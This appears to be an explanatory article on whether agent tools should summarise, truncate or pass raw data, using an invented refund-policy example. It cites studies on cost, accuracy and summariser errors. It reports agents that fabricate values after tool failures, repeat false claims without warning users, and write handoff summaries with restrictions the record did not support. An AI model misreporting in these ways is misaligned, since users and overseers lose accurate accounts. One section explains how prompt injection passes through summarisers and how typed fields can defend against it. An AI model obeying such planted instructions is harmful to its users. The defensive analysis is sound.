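# Should tools summarise or pass raw data to AI agents? Errors, checkable answers and user control

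## From tool call to what the agent reads

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by taking actions, such as searching a database or sending an email, and reading each result before choosing the next action. The model itself only produces text, so it acts through tools, which are ordinary software that runs at its request and returns data. Companies use tools to give agents access to company data, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used open standard for connecting tools to agents.

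A tool often has access to much more data than the agent needs. A refund policy may be thirty pages long when the answer to a customer's question depends on one line. Somebody has to decide whether the agent gets all thirty pages, a summary, or a table of contents with a way to open the rest. This decision affects what the agent does next, because the agent has no other information about the document. It also affects whether the customer can later check the answer.

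### The loop and its limits

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, written for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the basic exchange as a loop. The developer's software sends the model the user's message and a list of available tools, each with a description of the inputs it takes. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs. The software runs the tool and sends the output back in a new request, together with the whole conversation so far. The model then calls another tool or writes its answer. It sees the tool's description and the returned result but not the tool's code, so a shortened result can look just like a complete one unless the text includes a notice that it was shortened.

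Models read text in tokens, each roughly a word or part of a word. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists dividing the number of characters by four as one option for builders who need a quick estimate of the token count. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can read at one time. Instructions, conversation, tool descriptions, tool results and the model's own output all count toward it. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a window of one million tokens for the company's current models and 200,000 for some older ones. Anthropic has elsewhere equated 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a 12,000-token document would be about 30 pages long.

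Thirty pages fit easily into either window, but there are still reasons to shorten them. Outputs pile up, and every later request carries them again. Accuracy and recall also fall as the window fills, an effect that Anthropic calls context rot. And agents seem not to use much of the text. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) traces what agents did with their tool outputs and finds that they later used 27% of the tokens on average and never used 36% of the outputs at all. The paper counts a line as used if the agent later refers to a value in it, such as a number or a file path, so a clause that the agent read and rightly set aside counts as unused. The unused share therefore probably overstates how much a tool could safely drop, and a tool can't use it to pick out the useful 27% in advance.

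The software that runs this loop is the harness. Joshi defines it as everything a multi-step agent needs between a person and the company serving the model, from the code that runs the tools to the display. The choice of harness matters a good deal. In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) put 116 questions about long past conversations to Claude Opus 4.6 in two harnesses, with text search as the tool and the results placed directly in the context window. The model scored 93.1% in the researchers' own harness and 76.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The harnesses differed in more than how they handled tool output (the researchers' own supplied fifteen retrieved passages before the first tool call), so the gap can't be attributed to any one way of delivering results.

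### Where text can be cut or rewritten

In this invented example, an online shop has a refund policy of 12,000 tokens. Section 2, near the beginning, allows returns for 30 days, but Annex B, near the end, allows 60 days for defective goods. On day 31, a customer with a faulty kettle asks the shop's support agent for a refund, and the agent calls a tool that looks up the policy.

Whoever maintains the source has the first say in what the agent reads. If the shop keeps its annexes in a separate file, even a perfect copy of the main file lacks the rule that the customer needs. The model then makes the tool call, where it can ask for a search term, a page range or a shorter format if the tool's author has provided those options. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* gives an example from the messaging service Slack, in which the agent chooses between a detailed response of 206 tokens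 and a concise one of 72. The concise response leaves out the identifiers that the agent would need to fetch the replies to a message.

The tool's author also decides what the tool does with the data before returning it. Anthropic advises authors to return only relevant data, for instance by offering a tool that searches logs instead of one that returns them in full. Some tools have a second model rewrite the data, as Claude Code's web-page reader does for most pages.

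The output then reaches the harness, whose builder sets more mechanical limits. According to Anthropic's documentation, when an agent requests a whole file that is too long, Claude Code returns the first page with a notice of how much the agent received and how to read on. A search for file names returns at most 100 results and indicates when it has left some out. Users can raise the limits on command output, up to a ceiling. Developers have less control when the model's provider runs the tool on its own servers, because the result reaches the model before it reaches them. They can only adjust the settings the provider offers, such as the maximum length for a fetched page in Anthropic's *web fetch tool*.

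The model then reads what the harness has let through, though it may still overlook a line, and it selects again when it writes its answer. If the conversation grows long, the harness may later remove that text from the context window or replace it with a summary. Finally, the harness's builder decides what appears on the person's screen. Joshi recommends keeping text meant for the person separate from text meant for the model, and notes that if a builder sends notices only to a log, the person never learns that old results have been removed from the model's context window. In a shop's chat window, the customer would normally see only the final answer.

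### Six forms of output

The result that reaches the agent takes one of six basic forms. These fall into groups according to whether the agent's copy is missing anything and, if so, whether the agent can still retrieve it.

| Form | What the agent receives | Is anything lost? | Can the agent get it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | The complete text, unaltered | No | Nothing to get back |
| Truncated | The text up to a fixed length | Yes, everything past the cut, whatever it contains | Only if the harness saved the full text and the agent has a way to open it |
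| Filtered by a rule | The lines or fields that match a pattern | Yes, everything that doesn't match | Usually, by calling the tool again with a different pattern |
| Summarised by a model | New text based on the data | Yes, including the original wording | Only if the agent has another route to the original |
| Summarised with citations | New text, with a pointer from each statement to its source passage | Yes, as with any summary | Yes for the cited passages, if the pointers open; the rest takes a search |
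| Stored with an outline | Headings or a preview, and a way to request parts | Not from the store, though the agent has read almost none of it | Yes, by asking |

The entries in the last column depend more on engineering than on the form itself. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark of long tasks for agents, truncates tool outputs at 100,000 characters but keeps the full text and gives the agent a tool to search and page through it. The original can also be kept when the output is summarised. The harness in *SoL-Pi* (2026) archives the exact output of software builds and tests and asks a cheaper model to extract the key evidence, while file reads and search results skip that step.

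Without such a safeguard, the loss of information matters most when the next reader is another program. *Solving Context Window Overflow in AI Agents* (2025) makes this objection to both truncation and summaries, focusing on chemistry and materials science, where one tool's complete output may be the next tool's input. Passing raw data also has a hard limit, since Anthropic's service rejects a request if the input alone exceeds the context window.

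An agent also needs a reason to look for missing information before it can recover it. According to Anthropic, until a recent version, Claude Code's text search returned "No files found" when the search pattern was malformed, even if the files contained the text. The agent could have searched again, but nothing in the result suggested that it should. A truncated document that ends at the close of a section poses the same problem because it looks complete.

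### The refund question under each form

The example assumes a cap of 4,000 tokens on each tool response, which a builder might choose for an agent that consults many documents in one conversation. The shop's whole policy would fit within the caps that large harnesses use, such as Claude Code's default, which Anthropic puts at 25,000 tokens. The example also assumes that the tool receives only the document's name, not the customer's question. The answers illustrate what a sensible agent would say given the text it had, and are not measured results.

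| Form | What the agent receives | Likely answer on day 31 | What the customer could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | All 12,000 tokens, Annex B included | Refund granted, unless the agent overlooks the annex | The exact wording of Annex B, if the agent quotes it |
| Truncated | The first 4,000 tokens, with the 30-day rule | Refund refused | The 30-day rule, which is genuine |
| Filtered by a rule | Paragraphs containing the word "return"; Annex B speaks of "sending back" goods | Refund refused | The 30-day rule, which is genuine |
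| Summarised by a model | "Customers may return goods within 30 days of delivery." | Refund refused | Very little, since the sentence appears nowhere in the policy |
| Summarised with citations | The same sentence, with a pointer to section 2 | Refund refused | Section 2, which supports the sentence |
| Stored with an outline | A list of headings, among them "Annex B: Defective goods" | Refund granted if the agent opens the annex, refused if it stops at section 2 | Any section, if the screen shows the outline |

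In three of the rows, the customer can check the refusal, find real support for it, and still not get money that the shop owes her. A citation lets her check the statement it supports, but not discover an exception that the summary left out. To find the exception, she would have to know that the annexes exist. She could learn this from the outline if someone showed it to her.

Small changes would reverse several of these answers. A filter on the word "days" would have let both rules through. An outline with the heading "Annex B: Supplementary provisions" would give the agent little reason to open the annex. The summary is the most sensitive to such changes. If the tool had received the question along with the document's name, the summarising model could have looked for faulty goods and would very likely have reported the 60 days. Much of the disagreement over summaries is therefore about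 how much information the tool has, when it summarises, about what the agent will need.

### Shortening one output and compressing the history

Harnesses also shorten text at a separate, later stage. As a conversation approaches a set size, many harnesses replace its older parts with a summary, which is called compaction. Joshi found one harness that does this when the context window is half full and another that does so at 85%. In elision, the harness removes only old tool outputs and leaves a short stub in place of each. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) describes a setup that keeps the tool's name and inputs in the history and replaces the output with a placeholder, but only if this frees at least 20,000 tokens. One variant in the paper first saves the full history to disk, because details that a summary omits would otherwise be lost.

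A tool that returns a summary leaves out the annex before the agent has made any decision, whereas compaction removes text that the agent has already read and may have acted on. The shop's agent could receive the raw policy, promise a customer the refund, and forty messages later, with only "returns: 30 days" left in its history, tell her that she is too late. Returning the raw policy does not prevent this. An experiment on compaction is also weak evidence about what a tool should return, since the agents in it had the chance to read the full text.

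### Three positions

There are three positions on what a tool should return. The first is that tools should summarise, because agents use only a fraction of what they receive and read less accurately as their context fills up. The second is that tools should return the data unaltered, because nobody can know which line will be decisive until the agent has read it. The third is that the harness should store the full data and give the agent an outline or a preview, so the agent can request the parts it needs.

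## The case for summarising

People who favour summaries argue that raw data can include text the agent doesn't need, which costs money and makes mistakes more likely. For example, if an AI support agent is handling a question about a faulty kettle and a tool returns the shop's whole refund policy, the agent also reads the rules on gift cards and overseas shipping, and reads them again on every later request. Some also argue that a summary protects the agent from hostile instructions hidden in the data.

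Supporters of summarising can fairly say that the tool in the refund example was badly designed, because it never received the customer's question. The tools they recommend either take a question from the agent or return output that the tool's developer has tailored to a particular job.

### Anthropic's advice to tool authors

Anthropic's September 2025 advice on writing tools starts from a difference between agents and ordinary software. A program can easily go through an address book one contact at a time, because computer memory is plentiful. An agent given the same address book has to read all of it, and the entries take up room in a limited context window. Anthropic therefore advises developers to offer a tool that searches for contacts instead of one that lists them, and more generally to return only "high signal" information.

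The same reasoning applies within a single record. Anthropic advises tool developers to leave out technical details, such as file-type codes and long identifiers, and to give the agent names instead. The company reports that replacing arbitrary strings of letters and digits with meaningful names, or even with numbers counting up from zero, significantly improved Claude's precision in retrieval tasks because the model hallucinated less. Some later tool calls need the original identifiers, so the Slack tool described earlier can also return a detailed response.

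Developers can also combine several tools into one. If a company's software has separate functions for a customer's profile, transactions and notes, Anthropic suggests a single tool that gathers the customer's recent and relevant information, so the agent makes one call instead of three. However, the developer has to decide what counts as relevant, usually before any customer has asked anything.

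For outputs that are still long, Anthropic recommends some combination of pagination, range selection, filtering and truncation, with instructions for the agent on narrowing its request. It gives Claude Code's default cap, mentioned earlier, as an example. Anthropic expects agents to handle longer contexts over time but thinks they will still need tools that limit their output.

None of this requires a model to rewrite the data. The advice supports the premise that agents work better with less text, but doesn't establish whether summarising is the right way to shorten it. As evidence, Anthropic reports better results on held-out tasks after Claude improved the company's internal tools, but those tests compared whole sets of tools, so they don't show how much the shorter outputs contributed.

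*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a design that goes further. An early version of its agent kept every output in full, and one long test run could take up 30,000 tokens. The builders mainly worried that long outputs would crowd out the user's request and their own instructions, which are supposed to steer the agent. They gave each type of tool its own summariser, which typically produces 50 to 200 characters, and the same kind of test run now takes fewer than 100 tokens in most cases. This suits test runs better than file reads, since an agent mostly needs to know which tests failed. When the agent reads a file, the summariser replaces it with a line giving its length, so the agent has to open the file again if it needs the contents.

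### How WebFetch summarises a page

WebFetch, the Claude Code web-page reader mentioned earlier, does have a model rewrite the data. Shilkov (2025), in *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools*, worked out its design by inspecting the running program, and Anthropic's documentation covers much of the same ground. Together they give this sequence:

1. Claude supplies a web address and a prompt, which is usually a question about the page. The tool requires both.
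2. The tool switches the address to a secure connection if necessary and checks whether Anthropic allows fetches from that site.
3. It downloads the page. If the site redirects to a different host, the tool returns the new address and Claude has to make a second call.
4. It converts the page to Markdown, a plain-text format that keeps headings and links but drops the layout code. It reads up to 100,000 characters per call.
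5. A separate model receives the text, followed by Claude's prompt, and writes an answer.
6. Claude receives that answer instead of the page.

In October 2025, Shilkov found that the separate model was Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's small models. Its instructions were to answer concisely from the page alone, to limit quotations to 125 characters and to reword everything else. Shilkov guesses that Anthropic chose this design to lower costs, resist prompt injection and reduce copyright risk. He notes that a converted page is often 10 to 100 kilobytes, which would otherwise take up space that Claude could use for the code it is working on.

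The design has since changed slightly. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Tools reference* described "a small, fast model" and a fixed limit on long pages. A month later, the company mentioned only a separate model call, so the current model may be larger. Recent versions of Claude Code also show Claude how much of a long page it has not read, so it can fetch the next part.

Anthropic writes that the separate summarising call happens "for most fetches" but doesn't list the exceptions. An unofficial *source dump of claude code* contains a test with three conditions: the site is on a preapproved list, the server delivers Markdown, and the text is below a set length. Pages that meet all three apparently reach Claude unsummarised, though the code may be out of date. This exception is consistent with the case for summarising, because a short, clean page takes few tokens to read in full, and Anthropic's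 preapproved sites hold software documentation, where the exact wording of a command matters.

Anthropic acknowledges that the tool loses information, calling it "lossy by design". The prompt determines what reaches Claude, so if the tool answers that a page doesn't mention something, that may only be because the prompt didn't cover it. For the refund policy, the prompt "How long does a customer have to return a faulty kettle?" would probably bring back the 60 days, while "What is the return period?" might well bring back only the 30. Anthropic suggests fetching the page again with a more specific prompt, or downloading the unprocessed page with the command-line program curl.

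### What a long output costs

Each request includes every output still in the conversation, so an output of *s* tokens adds *s* × *n* input tokens over *n* requests. Over 20 requests, the 12,000-token refund policy adds 240,000 tokens. A 300-token summary adds 6,000, plus the tokens the summarising model uses to read the policy once. *ComplexMCP* (2026), a benchmark for agents with many tools, gives the example of a task with 11 rounds of tool calls, in which the opening prompt counts 12 times, for a total of about 360,000 tokens.

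Prompt caching makes the repetition much cheaper. The provider keeps a processed copy of the conversation and charges less when the next request begins with the same text. The first reading (a cache write) costs slightly more than usual, and each later one (a cache read) costs a fraction of the normal price. If the price is *w* for a cache write and *r* for a cache read, the output costs *s* × (*w* + (*n* − 1) × *r*).

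The discount for cache reads has grown. *Contextual Memory Virtualisation* (2026) lists February 2026 prices for Claude Opus 4.6 of $5.00 per million tokens of ordinary input and $0.50 for a cache read, or one tenth as much. For the newer Opus 5.5, *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* lists $4.40 for ordinary input, $5.50 for a cache write and $0.22 for a cache read, or one twentieth of the ordinary input price. The following totals for the refund policy over 20 requests use those prices. The last two rows include the cost of the summariser's input and output, at the same paper's prices for a very cheap model and a mid-priced one.

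| What Opus 5.5 receives | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|
| The raw policy, 12,000 tokens | $1.06 | $0.116 |
| A 300-token summary by GPT-6 Luna | $0.028 | $0.004 |
| A 300-token summary by Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $0.056 | $0.033 |

The summary is cheaper in every case, but caching shrinks the saving from about a dollar to 11 cents or less. Caching also makes the choice of summariser matter more. With caching, most of the cost in the last row comes from Sonnet 5.5 reading the policy once.

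Eleven cents still adds up for a company whose agents make thousands of calls a day. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* finds that cache reads account for up to 73% of the total cost in long sessions, despite the discount, because each request re-reads so much text. A tool that summarises its output before the agent sees it also avoids a later charge. A cached copy is only valid up to the first change, so a harness that trims an old output has to pay for a fresh reading of everything after it.

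If a poor summary makes the agent ask again, each new request re-reads the whole conversation. At 100,000 tokens, that costs 2.2 cents in cache reads on Opus 5.5, so about five extra requests would cancel the 11-cent saving.

Tool outputs may not be the best place to save tokens, either. *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026) compares two ways of saving tokens in Claude Code sessions with additional MCP tools attached. Compressing content saved 18,000 tokens in one session and 28,000 in another, while leaving out the definitions of unneeded tools saved 392,000 and 1,220,000. The comparison favours the second method because it counts definitions on every request but content only once. However, the sessions had 12 and 34 requests, so counting the content savings on every request would bring them to at most 216,000 and 952,000, which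 is still less. The result depends on having many tools. Leaving out definitions saved almost nothing for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which had only nine.

### Whether long outputs distract agents

If prices keep falling, cost will become a weaker reason to summarise. The argument from accuracy would remain, since it is based on the claim that irrelevant text leads agents to make more mistakes, whatever the price.

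In *LongFuncEval*, Kate, Pedapati and colleagues (2025) tested this directly on tool outputs. They merged real responses from five travel-booking tools into lists of 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 tokens. Each longer list began with the whole of the shorter one, and the questions always concerned the first record, so the lists differed mainly in how much other material followed. Some questions asked for a single value, such as a rental car's cleanliness rating. Others required the model to filter or combine records, for example to find the lowest price.

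Most models did worse as the list grew. GPT-4o went from 69% correct to 64%, a relative drop of 7%. Llama 3.1 70B went from 74% to 35%, and Mistral Large from 72% to 6%, a relative drop of 91%. Part of the loss came from the answer's position. The question followed the data, so the first record was farthest from it, and all the models did better at 80,000 tokens when the relevant record came eighth. A summary would help with both problems by shortening the text and bringing the answer closer to the question.

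The refund policy is 12,000 tokens, about as long as the shortest list in this experiment. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether returning one such document in full does any harm. They are more relevant to tools that return hundreds of records and to long conversations that accumulate several documents.

Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, found the same decline with length in a follow-up study of 15 models. They also found, less favourably for summarising, that models writing code to extract the answer were most accurate when given the full response, provided it fitted in the context window. The researchers left summaries out of the main experiment because summarising had lost information in early trials.

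The models in both studies are now old. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested newer ones on complete tasks, such as collecting exam dates from a course website and a mailbox and entering them in a spreadsheet. It adapted 15 tasks from *The Tool Decathlon*, adding courses, emails or products to the data while keeping the instructions the same. It measured size by the number of tokens an agent would have to read to see everything relevant. Each model attempted 75 versions at each size, and an attempt counted as a success only if the final result was entirely correct.

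| Model | 8K tokens | 16K | 32K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 84.0% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 57.3% | 40.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78.7% | 80.0% | 61.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

These are steep declines, but distraction is only one possible cause. An agent with 200 exams to enter has more chances to make a mistake than one with 20. Opus 4.5 also has a context window of 200,000 tokens, so at the largest size it could not hold everything at once. The models date from late 2025, and current ones may do better.

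The individual failures are more informative than the totals. One agent found a vibration reading of 1.61 for a machine and later wrote it down as 2.46. Another ignored an instruction to keep the column names of an existing file. Both had the information they needed but didn't use it, and a shorter context might prevent such mistakes. A third agent, however, failed because it read too little. It looked at the first 100 products in a shop that had more than 200, found no match and stopped. Zeng and colleagues also found that models which retrieved more tool output tended to score higher.

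Shortening an agent's history can help even when the tools return everything. In *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026), an agent that filled in expense reports completed 71.0% of them with its full history and 91.6% when the harness kept only the last five tool calls and a summary of earlier progress. Like other tests of compaction, this is only weak evidence that tools should summarise.

*Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) examines 142 failed tasks from five benchmarks, run with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3, and identifies the first step at which each went wrong. One category of failure is when an agent has the right data but processes it incorrectly. In one case, an agent working with customer records collected every case-handling time it needed but miscalculated the average. The researchers attribute 25% of GPT-4.1's failed airline tasks, 67% of its failed retail tasks and 33% of its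 failed customer-relationship (CRM) tasks to such mistakes.

These percentages need some caution because they don't match the paper's table of failure counts for GPT-4.1, which lists 5 of 12 airline failures (42%), 5 of 11 retail failures (45%) and 1 of 6 CRM failures (17%). The paper does not reconcile the two sets of figures, and the number of cases is small either way.

Song and colleagues' follow-up test is better evidence than the percentages. When they gave the model only the information needed for the step it had failed, such as the list of times, it consistently got the step right. The model could evidently do the arithmetic, and they conclude that the surrounding instructions, messages and tool outputs had distracted it.

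Long outputs also caused agents to reach task limits. Each task allowed 20,000 tokens, and one CRM tool could return more than 200 cases at once. To get an average, the agent then had to write the cases out again as input for a second tool. Five of the six CRM failures with GPT-4.1 came from running out of tokens or turns.

Song and colleagues addressed this by moving the calculation into the tool. A product search, for instance, also returned the products sorted by price. Failures to process tool output then fell from five to one in the retail tasks and from five to two in the airline tasks. Ordinary code did the sorting, so no second model could misread the data. The output kept the full list and became slightly longer.

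In the medical tasks, the problem was a tool that returned only part of a patient's records by default. The agents often didn't realise this, and ten of GPT-4.1's tasks failed because the agent had not found all the data it needed. When the researchers added the total number of records to the output, all ten failures disappeared. Four tasks then ran out of tokens or turns instead, and costs in the medical tasks rose by about 30% because the agents were now reading the records they had previously missed.

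### Summaries as protection against prompt injection

A web page can contain text meant for an AI agent rather than human visitors. If the agent treats that text as an instruction, it may do something its user never asked for. This is called prompt injection, and it is a serious risk for an agent that can send emails or issue refunds.

Shilkov suggests that WebFetch offers some protection because an attacker has to deceive two models. The first, the summariser, reads the page only to answer a question about it. The second, which controls the tools, sees only the reworded answer. If the summariser has no tools of its own, misleading it does no direct damage, and its answer may leave out the hostile text.

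Shilkov calls this speculation and says the protection is "not bulletproof". He ran no attacks to see how often it works. Anthropic discusses the loss of information in its description of WebFetch but does not present the summary as a defence.

The summariser can itself be misled, because it is also a language model. It receives the page and the question as one stretch of text, and nothing in that format guarantees that it will treat the page only as data. In the version that Shilkov inspected, the page came first, followed by the question and the rules in the same message. A misled summariser could report something false or repeat a hostile instruction from the page in its own words. The agent might then trust the summary more than it would have trusted the page, because the summary comes from the agent's own tool and leaves out the surroundings that made the instruction look suspicious.

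False statements get through even more easily. If a fraudulent page gives a refund period of 300 days, an accurate summary will repeat the figure. The agent may also have another way to reach the page. Anthropic suggests using curl to get the unprocessed text, which is useful when a summary has left something out, but an agent that does this reads the page with no filter.

A stricter design replaces the prose with typed fields. The tool's author decides in advance what the summariser may return, and ordinary software rejects anything else. For the refund policy, one field might give the return period as a whole number from 0 to 365, and another might give yes or no for whether the shop covers return postage. These two fields allow 366 × 2 = 732 possible outputs. None of them is a sentence, so a hostile page cannot use them to tell the agent to send an email. It can still make the summariser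 return a wrong value, which could cost the shop money. Adding even one free-text field, such as "other remarks", would again give the page a way to pass instructions to the agent.

A strict form can leave out information, as it does in the kettle example. The tool has only one field for the return period, so it can report 30 days or 60, but not that the shop has one rule for ordinary returns and another for defective goods. To report both rules, the tool's author would have had to know about Annex B when designing the form.

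## The case for passing the data unaltered

People who want tools to pass on data unaltered argue that any summariser has to guess what the agent will need, and that the agent can't tell from the summary when the guess was wrong. They add that a summariser's mistakes look just like facts, and that the same call can return different text on different days.

### Deciding too early what matters

Giving the summariser the agent's question makes it easier to guess what information the agent will need, but that can change during a conversation. Suppose the customer first asks how long she has to return a kettle. The agent passes the question to the tool, which returns a summary giving the limit as 30 days. Two messages later, she mentions that the kettle has stopped heating. An agent that received the whole policy already has Annex B in its context window, but one that received the summary has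 to infer that a fault might change the answer and call the tool again.

*Return Facts, Not Interpretations*, by a developer named Johnny, gives an example from Verdex, a set of MCP tools for exploring web pages. One tool takes an element on a page, such as a button, and lists the elements that enclose it, which helps an agent write automated tests. The first version also guessed what the enclosing element was, returning the label "product-card", a confidence score of 0.85 and a recommendation to use that element. On a page of user profiles, the tool labelled the profile cards as product cards, the agent accepted the label, and its tests broke. Johnny then removed the labels, scores and recommendations, leaving only facts such as each element's tag and attributes. He reports that the tool became more reliable and that its output also suited jobs such as debugging and accessibility checks.

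This is one developer's experience, without measurements, and the bad labels came from a fixed rule, not a summarising model. Johnny also recommends returning the "minimum sufficient facts" rather than everything, and the revised tool still leaves out the page's text and styling. On this view, tools should still interpret data when the right answer is the same for every task, as when they parse a data file or calculate compound interest. The objection is to tools making judgements that depend on the task, such as whether Annex B matters, which depends on what the customer says about her kettle.

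### Five ways a summary can fail

The following table extends the invented refund example.

| Failure | What the source says | What the summary says | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 30 days for returns in section 2, and 60 days for defective goods in Annex B | "Customers may return goods within 30 days." | The shop refuses a refund that it owes |
| Lost qualifier | "Customers may send back defective goods within 60 days." | "Customers may send back goods within 60 days." | The shop refunds a working kettle on day 45 |
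| Overgeneralisation | "During the December courier strike, we refunded return postage." | "The shop refunds return postage." | The agent promises money that the shop doesn't pay |
| Invented detail | Nothing about receipts | "Customers need a receipt." | A customer without a receipt gives up |
| Merged sources | The shop gives refunds for 60 days, and the manufacturer's warranty covers repairs for two years | "Customers can get a refund on faulty goods for two years." | The agent promises a refund that the shop doesn't owe |

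Losing one word, "defective", changes the policy. The shorter sentence is grammatical and sounds like a rule a shop might have, so the agent has no reason to doubt it.

A reader who checked each sentence of a summary against the source could catch the last four failures, but not the omission, because the remaining sentence is accurate.

### Measured error rates

Vectara, which sells software for detecting hallucinations (here, statements that a source doesn't support), asked models to summarise more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens on subjects such as law, medicine and finance. It told them to use only the given passage and to keep each summary below 20% of the passage's length. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest error rate, with unsupported material in 3.3% of its summaries. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%. Longer and more technical articles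 generally led to more errors.

These figures are rough, because Vectara used its own detection model to identify the errors. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), which also describes work at Vectara, acknowledges the limitations of current detectors and introduces a judge model that uses human-labelled hallucinations. The summarising models tested are also about a year old. Still, several of the strongest did worse than a small, cheap model, so a more capable summariser isn't necessarily more faithful.

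*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts, looking for lost qualifiers and overgeneralisation. A conclusion counted as generalised if it made an unquantified claim about a whole category, used the present tense for a result, or recommended an action. One abstract reported that two weekly doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, dropping the doses, the comparison and the period.

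Of the 100 medical abstracts that they used to test the newer models, 20% contained a generalised conclusion. The models' summaries of the same abstracts contained one much more often:

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that also asked for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
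| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a tool's author can't rely on that instruction. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, worked better. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at zero than at 0.7. The Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals, although the share of generalised conclusions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was twice as high.

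Science writers often exaggerate too, but Peters and Chin-Yee found that expert summaries of 100 medical articles in *NEJM Journal Watch* did not generalise significantly more than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of the same articles as in the experts'. Some of these differences may be harmless, since a change of tense was enough to count and the researchers did not assess whether the broader claims were justified.

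The habit may come from how models judge such claims. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), language models rated unquantified scientific claims higher than laypeople and experts did. ChatGPT-5 also preferred them for reporting science, while the human respondents disfavoured them.

None of this work tested the kind of summary that a tool usually writes for an agent. WebFetch's summariser, for example, answers a specific question, while the models in these tests summarised a whole text. Answering a question might lead to fewer errors, because the summariser writes less, but more omissions, because it drops whatever seems unrelated. Neither Vectara nor Peters and Chin-Yee measured omissions in general, so their results don't show how often a summariser would miss Annex B.

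### Whether the agent can notice a mistake

An agent can sometimes recognise a false claim because it conflicts with what the model learned in training. An omission is harder to notice. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) provides the closest evidence, from agents whose tools had failed. In 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt, the agents gave a value that the tool had never returned or made up a reason for withholding one. This happened mostly when nothing in the output indicated the failure. Agents that were told about the failure reported it honestly. An incomplete summary differs from a failed call, but it also gives the agent no sign of a problem if the text doesn't mention the gap.

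In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) asked agents to summarise three documents with the help of a subagent, an agent that does part of a job for another agent. For each document, the subagent returned a five-sentence summary without the source text. The researchers had replaced one main claim in each summary with a false one. For example, one summary stated that the Transformer, the design behind most language models, uses convolution instead of attention. Averaged over 14 models, the agents repeated the false claim in 40.1% of cases. When agents had to answer questions about long documents from a subagent's report, the figure rose to 94.7%.

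Agents repeated fewer false claims about papers published before their training data ended, probably because they already knew some of those papers. But they are unlikely to know a particular shop's refund policy. Agents also rarely told users about their doubts. Across the study's tools, they sometimes questioned a result in their reasoning, or even stated the correct answer, and then gave the user the false one without a warning.

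Agents don't seem to trust summaries more than other tool output, though. Yang and colleagues also planted plausible false values in web search results, and the agents adopted them in 68.0% of cases. Passing on raw data doesn't correct errors in the source, but it prevents a summariser from adding more, which is useful because agents so often miss errors.

### Different text from the same call

Models usually choose each word partly at random, so a summariser can return different text for the same document and question. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) asked GPT-5.2 ten times who the best Twitch streamers were, gave it the same six web pages each time, and got ten different answers. One streamer appeared in all ten and another in only two. *Not too long do read* (2025) also found marked instability in very short model-written summaries of scientific papers, including extreme variation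 in length.

Two of the shop's customers with the same faulty kettle could therefore get different answers on the same day. An engineer investigating the complaint might run the same call and get a correct summary. Raw output is easier to test. *Methodology*, an independent tester's notes on Anthropic's web fetch tools, compares two ways of measuring how much of a page arrives. Claude's estimates of the number of characters varied between runs, while code that counted them in the raw text gave an exact and reproducible result.

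A tool's author can reduce the variation by setting the temperature to zero, or remove it by storing each summary and reusing it. But any mistake in a stored summary then reaches every customer. Errors can also be quite stable even when the wording varies. Peters and Chin-Yee ran several models repeatedly on the same texts and found no significant change in how often the models overgeneralised.

### Summaries passed between agents

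A subagent that reports back is also a summarising tool. It may read twenty documents and return one page, and the main agent can work only from that page. If the subagent's own tools return summaries, the page condenses text that has already been summarised.

In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) had an agent work on a task, such as correcting customer records or publishing a report, and write a handoff summary. A new instance, usually of the same model, then continued the work from the summary without seeing the earlier history or even the user's request. Unlike the agents in most tests of compaction, this second agent had never read the original text, so the results are more relevant to tool output.

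Each task came with a record of which actions the agent was allowed to take, and Chu checked the summaries against it. On new tasks, 1.2% of summaries by Qwen3-8B and 2.4% of those by gpt-oss-20b contained a restriction that wasn't supported by the record. Unsupported permissions appeared in 0.1% of Qwen3-8B's summaries and 1.3% of gpt-oss-20b's. These are minimum figures, because the AI readers that confirmed the errors only read summaries that a rule-based filter had flagged.

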